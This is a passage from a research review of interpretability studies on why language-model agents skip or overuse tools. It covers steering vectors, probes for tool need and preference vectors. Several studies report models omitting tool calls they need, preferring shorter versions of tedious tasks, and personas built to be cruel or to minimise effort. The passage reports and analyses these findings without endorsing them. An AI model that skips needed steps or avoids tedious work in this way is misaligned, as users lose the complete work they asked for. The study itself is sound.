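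At the last layer, steering amounts to raising the score of the tool's name. In the middle layers, steering works almost as well without the component that raises that score, so the model's state already affects the choice of tool before the model favours a particular word. The researchers picked the middle layers where the steering direction had its largest lead, which inflates the result, but the direction also led at those layers when they held out different requests.

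The state in those layers may still reflect the request more than the model's choice. On one benchmark, a text encoder given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the tool vectors did. To separate the two, the researchers shuffled lists of similar tools, which sometimes changed a model's answer even though the request stayed the same. In those cases, the last-layer state of Gemma 3 4B matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer given under the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only Gemma passed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Qwen passed when they read the state after the opening of the answer, but they added that test after seeing the first results.

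A vector that represents "this request is about the weather" would look the same whether or not the model avoids the weather tool, so finding that vector is not evidence of reluctance.

### Steering at the headings

In their July paper, Chen and colleagues made models write each step under a heading such as Reasoning, Code, Search or AskUser, the last of which puts a question to the user. They recorded the activations at the marker that begins each heading. For tool $k$, the vector is the average difference between Reasoning headings and that tool's headings over $N_k$ example transcripts:

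$$v_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\left(\bar h_{\text{Reasoning},i} - \bar h_{k,i}\right).$$

Adding $v_k$ when the model is about to write a heading makes it more likely to reason and less likely to call the tool. Removing the component of the activations along $v_k$ should have the opposite effect. The table gives the average number of tool calls per question, with the Code vector applied to maths problems and the Search vector to questions about current facts.

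| Model | Code: unsteered | Code: vector added | Code: component removed | Search: unsteered | Search: vector added | Search: component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 | 0.56 | 4.82 | 1.67 | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 | 0.35 | 2.25 | 2.05 | 1.50 | 3.87 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 | 0.52 | 2.66 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.87 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 1.73 | 1.48 | 3.20 |
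| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 | 0.82 | 4.31 | 2.08 | 1.90 | 2.99 |

Removing the component raised tool use in every case, and adding the vector lowered it in every case except Mistral-Nemo's searches. The AskUser vector had both effects in all five models. Suppression was much weaker for Search than for Code, probably because the models could often do the maths themselves but could not know current facts. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.3% on maths and from 56.0% to 45.0% on current facts.

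The team tested whether the vector merely suppressed the written heading "Code". They built it from transcripts with headings, then applied it while Llama-3.1-8B wrote its actions in JSON, a structured data format, without that heading. Calls still fell by 63.9%, and accuracy was almost unchanged. A vector built from JSON transcripts reduced calls by only 15.5% when the model used headings, so the vector depends partly on the format. With the heading renamed "Action_B", the vector reduced calls by 70.3%, compared with 94.6% under the original name. The team ran these controls on only one model and only on maths.

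None of this shows that the Code vector is specific to code. The team applied each vector only to questions that suited its own tool, so a vector that suppressed every tool equally could have produced the same results. The paper's evidence for specificity comes from the geometry of the vectors.

#### Two peaks and little overlap

In unsteered runs, activations at tool headings pointed away from the vectors on average, but not consistently. Their cosine similarities with each vector were widely spread and often had two peaks, with some activations pointing away from the vector and others towards it, so the average can fall between the two groups and represent neither. If each vector marked a stable direction for not using a tool, the activations should consistently point away from it.

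In Llama-3.1-70B, the activations at tool headings were nearly at right angles to the vector, but a linear probe could still tell Code headings from Reasoning headings perfectly. With steering along the probe's direction, the model made 1.235 calls per question, compared with 0.235 for the original vector and 1.680 for a random one. Finding the direction that best predicts a tool call is therefore a poor way to find the one that best prevents it.

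The vectors for different tools also differed considerably. Cosine similarities between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.64, with Code and Search the most alike in every model. The team also compared the 10% of dimensions with the largest values in each vector. Any two tools shared 11% to 23% of the dimensions selected for either one, and all three shared 4% to 7% of those selected for any of them. The team concludes that the tools have largely distinct internal signatures.

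That conclusion needs some qualification, because the measured similarities are weak evidence either for or against a shared state for calling tools. The overlap is small but well above chance, since two random selections of 10% would overlap by about 5%, and three by about 0.4%. Some of the overlap arises because the team built each vector starting from the Reasoning state. If the Reasoning, Code and Search states were equally long and all at right angles to one another, the Code and Search vectors would still have a cosine of 0.5.

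### Missed calls and a handful of neurons

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) looked directly at calls that a model should have made but didn't. The researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt from six models. They kept the prompts on which a model made the needed call every time or never, and trained probes on individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. The probes predicted missed calls before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.895 to 1.000, and in some tests they needed only one or two neurons. Leaving out the prompts with mixed results makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

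Random sets of neurons, of the same size and from the same layers, detected missed calls about as well as the neurons that Ke and colleagues' probes relied on most. The information is spread so widely that almost any sample contains it, so calling the selected neurons "reluctance neurons" would be misleading. Intervening on them also had no larger effect than in the controls.

They did find directions that controlled calling, built from thousands of neurons that contributed most to the residual stream. Steering along these directions raised or lowered the model's tendency to call tools in general. In Qwen3-14B, for example, one setting reduced the rate of calls on prompts that offered no tool from 42.0% to 2.3%, but it also reduced the rate of correct calls on prompts that required a tool from 76.7% to 58.1%. The team then applied steering only when a probe predicted an error. Averaged over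 the six models, correct calls on prompts that required a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%, while needless calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%.

The study counts a missed search and a missed calculation as the same failure. Its probes may therefore detect that an agent is about to skip a needed tool without showing whether the agent treats that tool differently from others. A first step would be to compare the probes' scores for each tool on prompts where every tool is equally necessary.

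### How a general switch and tool-specific signatures fit together

One vector can turn tool calls on and off across many tools, yet the July vectors for Code, Search and AskUser look rather different. These findings are compatible if each tool's vector has a shared part $g$ and a part $s_k$ of its own:

$$v_k = g + s_k.$$

If the tool-specific parts are at right angles to the shared part $g$ and to each other, and each is the same length as $g$, then any two tools' vectors have a cosine of 0.5. Steering along either vector would still push the model along $g$ and affect every tool. In their August paper, Chen and colleagues propose a similar division to explain why their general vector worked on tools that were not used to build it.

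The format probably also explains some of the contrast. With Qwen3's call marker, the model decides whether to call a tool before it names one. In the July experiments, the same heading marker came before Reasoning, Code and Search, so the next word determined both whether the model called a tool and which one. A vector taken at that marker will mix the two decisions. The July and August papers also share no models, which may explain part of the difference.

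To test this directly, a researcher could use one model and one format, build a vector for each tool, remove the general vector from it, and steer with what remains. If the remainder for search reduced searches without affecting calculations, it would be a plausible place to look for avoidance of search. If it had no effect, the scattered signatures would probably just reflect the different kinds of request that each tool serves.

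### The same function under a different identity

Offering search alongside an equivalent tool, or twin, can also show which tools the agent avoids, provided the list includes an unrelated tool such as a calculator.

| What the agent does | Where the avoidance attaches |
|---|---|
| Neglects search, its twin and the calculator | Tool calls in general |
| Neglects search and its twin, but uses the calculator | The function, or the requests that need it |
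| Neglects search, but uses its twin and the calculator | The identity of the search tool |

Ordinary tool vectors don't help with the last row. Each tool's vector comes from requests that need that tool, and twins serve the same requests, so their vectors would be identical. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports a cosine of 0.973 between the Qwen 3 4B vectors for two near-twins, "find_flights" and "search_flights", compared with 0.776 for the weather and stock-price tools. Steering from "send_email" to "send_message" failed in every trial, although the shared first word could also explain that.

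A better contrast keeps the request fixed and changes the tool. The researcher shows the model each request $x_j$ twice, once with only the search tool and once with only its twin in the same position, and averages the difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[h(x_j,\text{search}) - h(x_j,\text{twin})\right].$$

Some evidence suggests that the activations would reflect such a change. In the tool-vector study, researchers deleted the tool that a request needed and left the request unchanged. The model's activations after the deletion predicted which tool it would choose instead better than its activations before the deletion. At the last layer, exactly one of the two predictions was correct in 21 cases, and in 18 of those it was the prediction from the activations after the deletion.

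Any two names will produce some difference, so the experiment also needs a control pair of twins that the agent uses equally often. When the search tool and its twin are both available, subtracting $d$ should make the agent use search as often as the twin, without changing how often it uses the calculator. Subtracting the control pair's difference should not affect the use of either search or the calculator. Swapping the names of search and its twin would show whether the neglect follows the name, as in the renaming experiments, or stays with the tool that returned errors earlier in the conversation.

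None of these studies ran this comparison or tested for a spontaneous aversion to a single tool. Gemma-4-E4B's and gpt-oss-20b's neglect of Python would be a good place to start, because adding a second Python tool under another name takes only a few lines in the prompt.

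## Judging that a tool is unnecessary

An agent may skip its search tool because it can answer the question without searching. This is the simplest internal cause of avoidance, and it involves no attitude towards the tool. Whether a tool is unnecessary depends on the model, since a large model may reliably do multiplication that a small one needs a calculator for.

A model needs a tool for a task if it fails without the tool and the tool would help. *To Call or Not to Call* measures the two conditions separately. Let $s_0(x)$ be the model's score on task $x$ without the tool, $s_1(x)$ its score when it has to use the tool, and $\theta$ the lowest acceptable score. The model needs the tool if

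$$s_0(x) < \theta \quad\text{and}\quad s_1(x) - s_0(x) > 0.$$

Searching often fails to improve an answer, even when the model answers poorly without it. In one study, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, described 500 entities taken from real chat logs. Without searching, it fell short on 350 of them, and searching improved only 44% of those answers. Searching also made 32% of the 150 good answers worse. An agent may therefore lose nothing by skipping a search on a question it can't answer.

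Avoiding a tool sometimes lowers a model's score a lot. On the same task, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B never searched when it had the choice, and scored 0.70 out of 1. When the researchers made it search every time, it scored 0.83. These scores don't show whether the model had judged the searches unnecessary.

### Reading need before the model answers

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests whether a model's activations carry information about whether it needs a tool. The researchers built 18 small environments in which a model may need a tool because a calculation is too large, a fact is unknown, or a procedure has too many steps to follow reliably. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. For factual questions, an easy task is to name the capital of France, and a hard one is to give the "coolant class" of Taskforce Nimbus-73, which exists only in the test. In three of the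 environments, each task is a chain of three interdependent steps.

The researchers forced six Qwen3 and Llama models to answer every task without tools. If a model failed, they labelled the task as needing a tool for that model. On average, the models solved 69.4% of easy tasks, 54.4% of medium ones and 15.5% of hard ones. The labels leave out the second condition, that the tool would help, but it usually would, because these tools run locally and return exact results.

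The researchers then trained a linear probe on 900 tasks to predict the labels from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On 2,250 other tasks, its AUROC (another name for AUC, where 0.5 is guessing) ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B. The probe was less accurate on unfamiliar material. Without retraining, the probe for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an AUROC between 0.675 and 0.803 on six sets of ordinary factual questions.

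The researchers also used the probe to guide the models. The software began each reply with a sentence in favour of either using a tool or answering directly, depending on whether the probe's score passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the six models made 38% fewer tool calls on average, and their accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

The models included in that average differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The 70B model's accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2% at every threshold the researchers tried, and its number of calls hardly changed. Its gain therefore probably came from starting the reply with any such sentence, not from the probe's output on individual tasks.

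The three-step chains are more relevant to avoidance because the Llama models called tools too rarely on them. Without guidance, Llama-3.3-70B made 985 calls on 450 chains and solved 62.4% of them. With guidance at the best threshold, it made 1,789 calls and solved 80.3%. At the threshold that most favoured direct answers, it made 1,074 calls and solved 69.9%, so the probe's predictions mattered this time. A model can evidently omit calls it needs even when its activations contain information about that need. But the software used this information to write a sentence into the reply, so the results don't show that the model uses it unaided.

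### The gap between judgement and action

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* more directly compares whether a model needs a tool with whether it calls one. The researchers put each question to a model ten times without a tool and counted the tool as necessary if the model failed even once. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. Models skipped a necessary tool or called an unnecessary one in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. The researchers also counted how often each model called the tool when it needed it and when it didn't.

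| Model | Arithmetic: called when needed | Arithmetic: called when not needed | Arithmetic: mismatch | Facts: called when needed | Facts: called when not needed | Facts: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

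Most of these models are only slightly more likely to call a tool when they need it, and Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator more often when it didn't need it. The mismatch rate is a poor measure of avoidance because it also counts needless calls. In seven of the eight cases, a model that never called a tool would have had a lower mismatch rate.

The strict labels also inflate the number of missed tool calls. A question that a model answers correctly 90% of the time has a 65% chance of being labeled as needing a tool, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. Skipping the tool on such a question is not a serious mistake. The researchers also did not check whether a search would have corrected the factual errors.

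Researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call the tool. They scored both by the correlation between predictions and labels, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Llama-3.1-70B, the tool-call probe reached 0.4 at over 90% of the layers and token positions tested, for both arithmetic and factual questions. The need probe reached 0.4 at 86% of them for arithmetic but only 40% for facts. A long sum looks hard, but the wording of a factual question gives little indication of whether the model knows the answer.

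Each probe defines a direction in the model's activations. In the late layers at the last token, the directions for need and action are nearly at right angles in all the models. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-70B, their cosine similarity was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for facts. In the two Qwen models, the directions partly align in some middle layers on arithmetic.

The angle between the need and action probes can't by itself establish why models so often don't call a tool they need, though the researchers take it as the explanation. If every activation had two coordinates that were always equal, a need probe that read the first and an action probe that read the second would have a cosine of 0, yet their scores would always agree. The low call rates when a tool is needed are better evidence of a gap between need and action than the angle is.

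To find where the gap arises, the researchers compared whether each question actually needed a tool, whether the need probe predicted that it did, and whether the model used one. In most cases where need and action didn't match, the probe's prediction was right and the model's action contradicted it, often when the probe's score was close to 0 or 1. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap. It is partly a result of the method, because they trained the probe, but not the model's actions, to match the need labels. Most of the errors were therefore likely to appear between the probe's prediction and the model's action.

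Steering along the action direction changes behaviour. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using only cases in which the model had made a needless call or missed a needed one. Steering away from a call prevented 94.5% to 100% of the needless calls. Steering towards a call induced all the missed calculator calls in both models, 98.4% of Llama's missed searches and 66.2% of Qwen's. The researchers chose the steering strength after trying several and report no comparison with random vectors, so these rates are less well supported than those of Gong and colleagues.

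There is no such evidence for the need probe, and the researchers say that its result "remains correlational". They consider steering along the probe's direction meaningless, because no output directly shows what a model has judged. But an experimenter could still do it and count the tool calls. If calls rose on questions the model can answer and fell on those it can't, the decision to call a tool would use the judgement. If nothing changed, the model might make the judgement without using it in the decision. Until someone runs this experiment, the claim that "the model knows that it needs a tool" means only that a probe can predict the model's failures.

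### Need and risk during longer tasks

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, looked for similar signals in recorded multi-step runs. They trained probes on features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. One probe predicted whether the next step required a tool, with 75.3% accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% in Gemma 3 27B. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate, at 81.8% and 81.0%, but their predictions are harder to trace to anything a person can inspect.

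The labels came from the recorded runs, so "need" here means need as the dataset defines it, whether or not the model could have managed without a tool. The strongest features for GPT-OSS-20B responded to things like numbers, measurements and legal language, so the probe may partly detect the kinds of topic for which the recorded agents used tools.

To test how much the probe relied on its most important features, Tatsat and Shater set them to zero at ten steps per model. Removing ten features reversed the probe's prediction at four of the ten steps for GPT-OSS-20B, and removing 200 reversed it at one of the ten for Gemma. Removing random features had a negligible effect. Because the ablation changed only the probe's input, not the model's own computation, it can show what the probe depends on but not why the agent calls a tool, as Tatsat and Shater acknowledge.

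A second probe classified the next tool call as low, medium or high risk, based on what the tool does. Looking something up was low risk, and sending an email was high risk. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was 90.3% accurate, only slightly better than the 88.8% that answering "low" every time would have achieved. It did correctly classify 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. An investigator could use such a probe to check whether an agent skips needed calls out of caution, by comparing the risk scores of the needed calls it skipped with those of the needed calls it made.

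When GPT-OSS-20B replayed recorded tasks, it failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that required one, but the need probe still detected the need at about 75.5% of those missed steps. On the main test data, the same probe detected 74% of all steps that required a tool, so the signal was about as easy to detect when the model missed the call as it was in general. This suggests that the model's decision to call a tool did not depend closely on the signal, because otherwise the signal should have been weaker at the missed steps.

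### Need or mere difficulty?

A probe might predict whether a tool is needed by recognising tasks that look hard. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on the activations of 60 models and could easily read how hard people find a problem, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 on competition maths. Steering a model along the difficulty direction towards "easier" also improved its accuracy, so this direction can affect what a model does.

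*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster et al., 2026) compared how difficult problems were for students with how often a model solved them. Probes on the model's activations predicted the students' difficulty much better than the model's success, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64. A need probe could therefore rely on a strong signal of general difficulty. Still, the probes for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did, so the activations must also carry information specific to the model. The correlation for the model's own success fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, which suggests that need may be harder to predict in advance in agents that reason at length.

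Probes may also rely on a request's wording as a shortcut. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect what a request requires, such as outside information, a calculation or a change to some external system. They then wrote requests with misleading cues. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. On ordinary requests, the probes for four models identified all the requirements correctly 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, compared with at most 86.0% for classifiers that saw only the text. On the misleading requests, the probes' accuracy fell to between 58.2% and 62.3%, and the text classifiers' to at most 38.6%. Wording therefore explains only part of the probes' success.

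*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* compares the need probe with a second probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, using each to guide the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At one threshold, the need probe gave 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 tool calls per task, and the difficulty probe gave 82.2% with 0.469. The advantage is small, and the need probe had 900 training tasks, compared with 600 for the difficulty probe. The researchers acknowledge that the need probe may still rely on superficial signs of difficulty.

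A cleaner control would vary whether the model needs a tool while keeping the questions similar. Researchers could invent several hundred facts, such as the coolant class of Taskforce Nimbus-73, and split them at random into two halves. They would train the model on the facts in the first half. For the second half, they would train it only on unrelated facts about the same entities, so that all the names became equally familiar. The test questions would then be equally hard for a person and equally oddly worded, but the model could answer only those from the first half without a tool.

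A need probe trained beforehand on other tasks should score the first half lower, while a probe that measures difficulty should score both halves the same. The experiment would also test whether the judgement affects behaviour. If the need probe's score fell for the facts the model had learned but the model kept searching for them, the judgement would have changed without affecting what the model does.

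### Needing a tool and not calling it

Suppose a probe passes this test and shows that an agent needs a search, but the agent doesn't make one. Several causes could explain this. The wording of the request may have suppressed the call, as in the experiments by Gong and colleagues. The model may rarely call any tool, like Qwen3-4B, which Chen and colleagues classify as an "under-user". Or the model may represent the search as unlikely to help. Probes can't yet test this last explanation, because the classifiers in *To Call or Not to Call* could predict need from activations but couldn't reliably predict whether a call would be useful.

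A model may even announce a tool call and then fail to write it. In one test with the 18 environments, the researchers told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. The two Llama models wrote that they would call one but then failed to produce valid calls. Llama-3.1-8B went from 3,708 calls to almost none, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. From the call log alone, the model would appear to be avoiding the tool almost entirely.

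On the factual questions, Qwen3-4B skipped 153 searches that it needed and made 189 that it didn't. An aversion to searching might explain the skipped searches, but it would make the unnecessary ones harder to explain. A weak link between needing a search and making one accounts for both.

Whether a model fails without a tool depends only on the model and the task, so a probe trained to predict such failures doesn't measure how the model evaluates the tool itself. For example, an agent with two equivalent search tools needs each one equally. If it regularly calls one and skips the other, lack of need can't be the reason. A plausible explanation is that the agent assigns the skipped tool a low value, but the tool's name, its place in the list or any errors it has returned could also explain the choice.

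## Disliking a tool: preference and emotion representations

To dislike a tool, a model would have to represent it as a bad choice, not just represent the facts that make it one. Suppose an agent keeps skipping the slower of two search tools. Its activations probably encode that the tool is slow, which is a descriptive representation. An evaluative representation would encode that the tool is a bad choice in the current context. If the user then says that the report isn't due until next week and that only completeness matters, the evaluative representation should weaken, but the descriptive one should stay the same because the tool is still just as slow.

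Researchers have looked for evaluative states in models choosing between tasks, but not yet between tools. Gilg and colleagues ran the most thorough search, applying their three tests (prediction, shifting and steering) to two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

### From choices to utilities

The team collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time in random order and let it choose which one to complete. They then gave each task a score, called its utility, so that the scores reproduced the choices as closely as possible. In the simplest model of this kind, the probability that the model chooses task A over task B is

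$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B),$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the utilities and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 84%.

Next, the team showed the model each task by itself and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the activations at the end of the request:

$$\hat\mu = w^\top x + b.$$

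The weights $w$ form the preference vector. The probe's input covers only one task at a time, so it can't succeed by detecting which of two options the model is about to name.

Utilities fitted this way are relative. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so a low score means only that the model prefers other tasks, not that it dislikes this one. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect a model's choices, deals with this by also letting the model opt out and setting the utility of opting out to zero. A negative utility then means that the model would rather opt out than do the task. For an agent, the natural zero point is answering without any tool.

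### Predicting, shifting and steering choices

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. To check whether the probe had learned only that maths problems are popular and harmful requests are not, Gilg and colleagues left out one topic at a time during training and tested the probe on that topic. The correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. They also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text is about. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes trained on either model's own activations, and the gap widened on left-out topics.

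In the second test, the team changed the model's preferences but kept the tasks the same. When the prompt said "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese moved with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. In a subtler version, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or hated a particular subject. Of 50 tasks, the one on that subject had the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

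The team also used a persona, Damien Kross, whose prompt says he enjoys cruelty. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and supplied an answer that carried out the request. With no persona, Gemma's probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average. With the Kross persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The text encoder also received the persona prompt, but its gap only shrank, from −3.23 to −1.01. The encoder's representation of the conversation was therefore not enough to produce the reversal.

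The reversal appeared only in Gemma, at the end of the supplied answer. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap narrowed towards zero without changing sign. The cheese and biography results held in both models, so they are stronger evidence that the state follows preferences.

To test steering, the team added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At a strength of 6% of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time. When the team reversed the signs, Gemma chose that task about 1% of the time. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. When both tasks were harmless and the team steered only one, subtracting the vector was very effective but adding it had little effect, perhaps because the model's preference for most ordinary tasks was already high.

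An earlier post about the same project reported a shift of only about 17 percentage points. The choice of layer may explain much of the improvement. The probe predicts preferences best around layer 32 of Gemma, but steering works best at layer 23 and has little effect above layer 35. The team chose the final range of steering strengths after seeing the results, so the jump from 1% to 99% shows what steering can do under favourable conditions.

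Steering failed in Qwen, moving choices by at most 6 percentage points in a small trial on ten pairs, compared with 94 in Gemma at a similar strength. This happened even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences more accurately than Gemma's. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, and the team notes that other researchers have found such models harder to steer with a single vector.

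Removing the vector from Gemma left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, including when the team removed it at layer 23. If the model used this state to choose, removing it should have changed more of them. Removing a random direction had a larger effect, leaving between 75% and 96% unchanged. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions, so removing this one has little effect. They also consider that one direction among 5,376 may be too little to matter, but that fits poorly with the effect of removing a random one. There is therefore strong evidence that the preference vector can change choices, but much weaker evidence that ordinary choices depend on it.

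### Good, true or merely accepted

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma and Qwen simple factual claims that both models could judge correctly. The average scores for true and false claims differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. A sceptic could conclude that the vector measures something like agreement rather than preference.

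Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, provide stronger evidence for this worry. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which its activations varied most. The model's position along this direction correlated with its answers at 0.892. They then computed a second direction from judgements of whether words were positive or negative, and a third from judgements of facts such as whether "a" comes before "b". Readings along the first direction correlated at 0.964 with readings along the second and at 0.995 with readings along the third. They call the first direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it carries both what the model rates as good and what it accepts as true.

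Steering along this axis changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When Lu and colleagues steered it towards the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that the claim was true. The model that Esakkiraja and colleagues steered likewise wrote reasons for skipping a tool call.

One reply is that the preference vector doesn't track truth itself. When the prompt told Gemma to play a compulsive liar, the vector's gap between true and false claims reversed, from +1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations, though only what the character preferred to say had changed. This doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because a liar also assents to different claims. The tasks are better evidence, because a request to solve a problem about cheese makes no claim that the model could accept or reject, yet the vector still follows the model's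 preference for it.

These models may place "good", "true" and "yes" on one scale. That would matter little for choices between tasks, but more for tools, because a tool's description contains claims. If the model has reason to doubt a description's claim that the tool returns complete results, a low reading might reflect disbelief in that claim rather than a low valuation of the tool.

An experimenter could separate a disbelief signal from a valuation by varying whether the tool's description is true and whether it is favorable. The description could include the wrong release year, which doesn't affect the tool's worth, or a true statement that each search costs the user five dollars. A disbelief signal should respond to the wrong year, and a valuation should respond to the price.

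### Whose preference it is

Even a genuine preference may belong to the character the model is playing. A chatbot normally plays a helpful assistant, but one paragraph in the prompt can make the same network play another character, such as Damien Kross, whose favourite tasks are among the assistant's least favourite. Someone who says "Gemma dislikes this task" may be describing only the assistant character.

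Gilg and colleagues tested whether different roles share any preference representations. They gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a contrarian and the evil character, and measured each one's utilities. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.146. If a probe trained only on the assistant merely predicted what the assistant would like, its predictions should therefore have correlated negatively with the evil persona's utilities. When applied to the evil persona's activations, however, its predictions correlated with that persona's utilities at +0.243. That correlation is weak, but for every pairing of the seven roles, the probe did better than the similarity between the two roles' preferences would suggest. Steering with the assistant's vector also moved the six personas' choices from about 5% to about 95% on average.

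When the experimenters applied the vector to the harmless task, the model chose that task even with the evil persona. If the vector only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely, it should have pushed the model towards the harmful task whichever task they applied it to.

So the role seems to set what the model prefers, while a state partly shared across roles represents the preference. How far this extends is uncertain. When a sadistic character was trained into Qwen's weights instead of described in a prompt, the assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 at predicting the assistant's. Both scores indicate almost no relationship.

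Agents have personas too, because the scaffold usually opens with role instructions. One of the team's personas, the slacker, has a prompt that begins "Effort is your enemy" and tells it to pick whichever task it can finish faster. An agent with that prompt would presumably skip a slow search tool, and that preference would come from the developer's instructions. Few developers write anything so blunt, but "be quick and don't waste the user's time" pushes the agent in the same direction. An investigator who finds a low valuation should therefore repeat the test under several role instructions. If the low valuation disappears under a neutral role, the investigator can say only that the agent, as configured, values the tool poorly. The investigator can attribute the valuation to the underlying model only if it persists when the role changes.

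### Tedious work

An agent may also avoid a tool because of the work that comes with it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other, and then do the version they picked. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, sorting words or writing Roman numerals. Others were creative, such as writing crossword clues, metaphors or joke expansions of acronyms.

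For each task, they fitted the probability of choosing the shorter version as

$$\Pr(\text{shorter}) = \sigma(a + b\log_2 T),$$

where $T$ is the average number of tokens the shorter version takes and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They then compared the average height of the curves for tedious and creative tasks over a model's usual range of lengths. Without this step, a model that simply liked short answers would look averse to tedium.

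Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and the gap tended to be larger in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned first and 0.58 among nine that did not, though the second correlation could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$). Wang and colleagues find the result surprising, since developers train models to do this kind of work.

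But the models might be avoiding the tedious tasks because of the risk of errors, not boredom. Unlike a metaphor, a temperature conversion has a right answer, and a model that does 160 conversions has twice as many chances to make a mistake as one that does 80. Long, repetitive tasks with no right answer, such as writing the same thank-you note to 80 different people, would help to tell these explanations apart.

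The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show what internal state produced the choices. It does suggest how someone could misread an agent's log. If the search tool returns ten results at a time and the agent has to page through forty screens, the agent may stop searching early because of the paging. Giving it a second tool that returns all the results at once would test this.

The models did not seem averse to tools in general. When Wang and colleagues gave them free time with a command line and web search, more capable models made more tool calls (correlation 0.65). GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, and Claude Opus 4.6 drew fractals. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and quit early, which would look much like dislike in a log.

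A model could also appear to dislike a tool because the tool is often used for dull requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the model's choices among 3,600 tasks. Apart from avoiding harm, the model tended to prefer difficult tasks, on a scale from 0 for a lookup with a one-word answer to 10 for research. Search tools handle many lookups, so a weak preference for those tasks could be mistaken for dislike of the tool.

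The same assessment includes conflicting evidence about difficulty. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, tested earlier versions of the model and found that it said it preferred complex tasks but did not choose them over simple ones. The wording of the question also affects the results. Anthropic asked for preferences in several ways, and most of the rankings correlated with the original ranking at 0.73 to 0.89. When it asked which task was most helpful, the correlation was only 0.48. Asking an agent which tool is most useful may therefore not measure which one it prefers.

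### Emotion vectors and preferences

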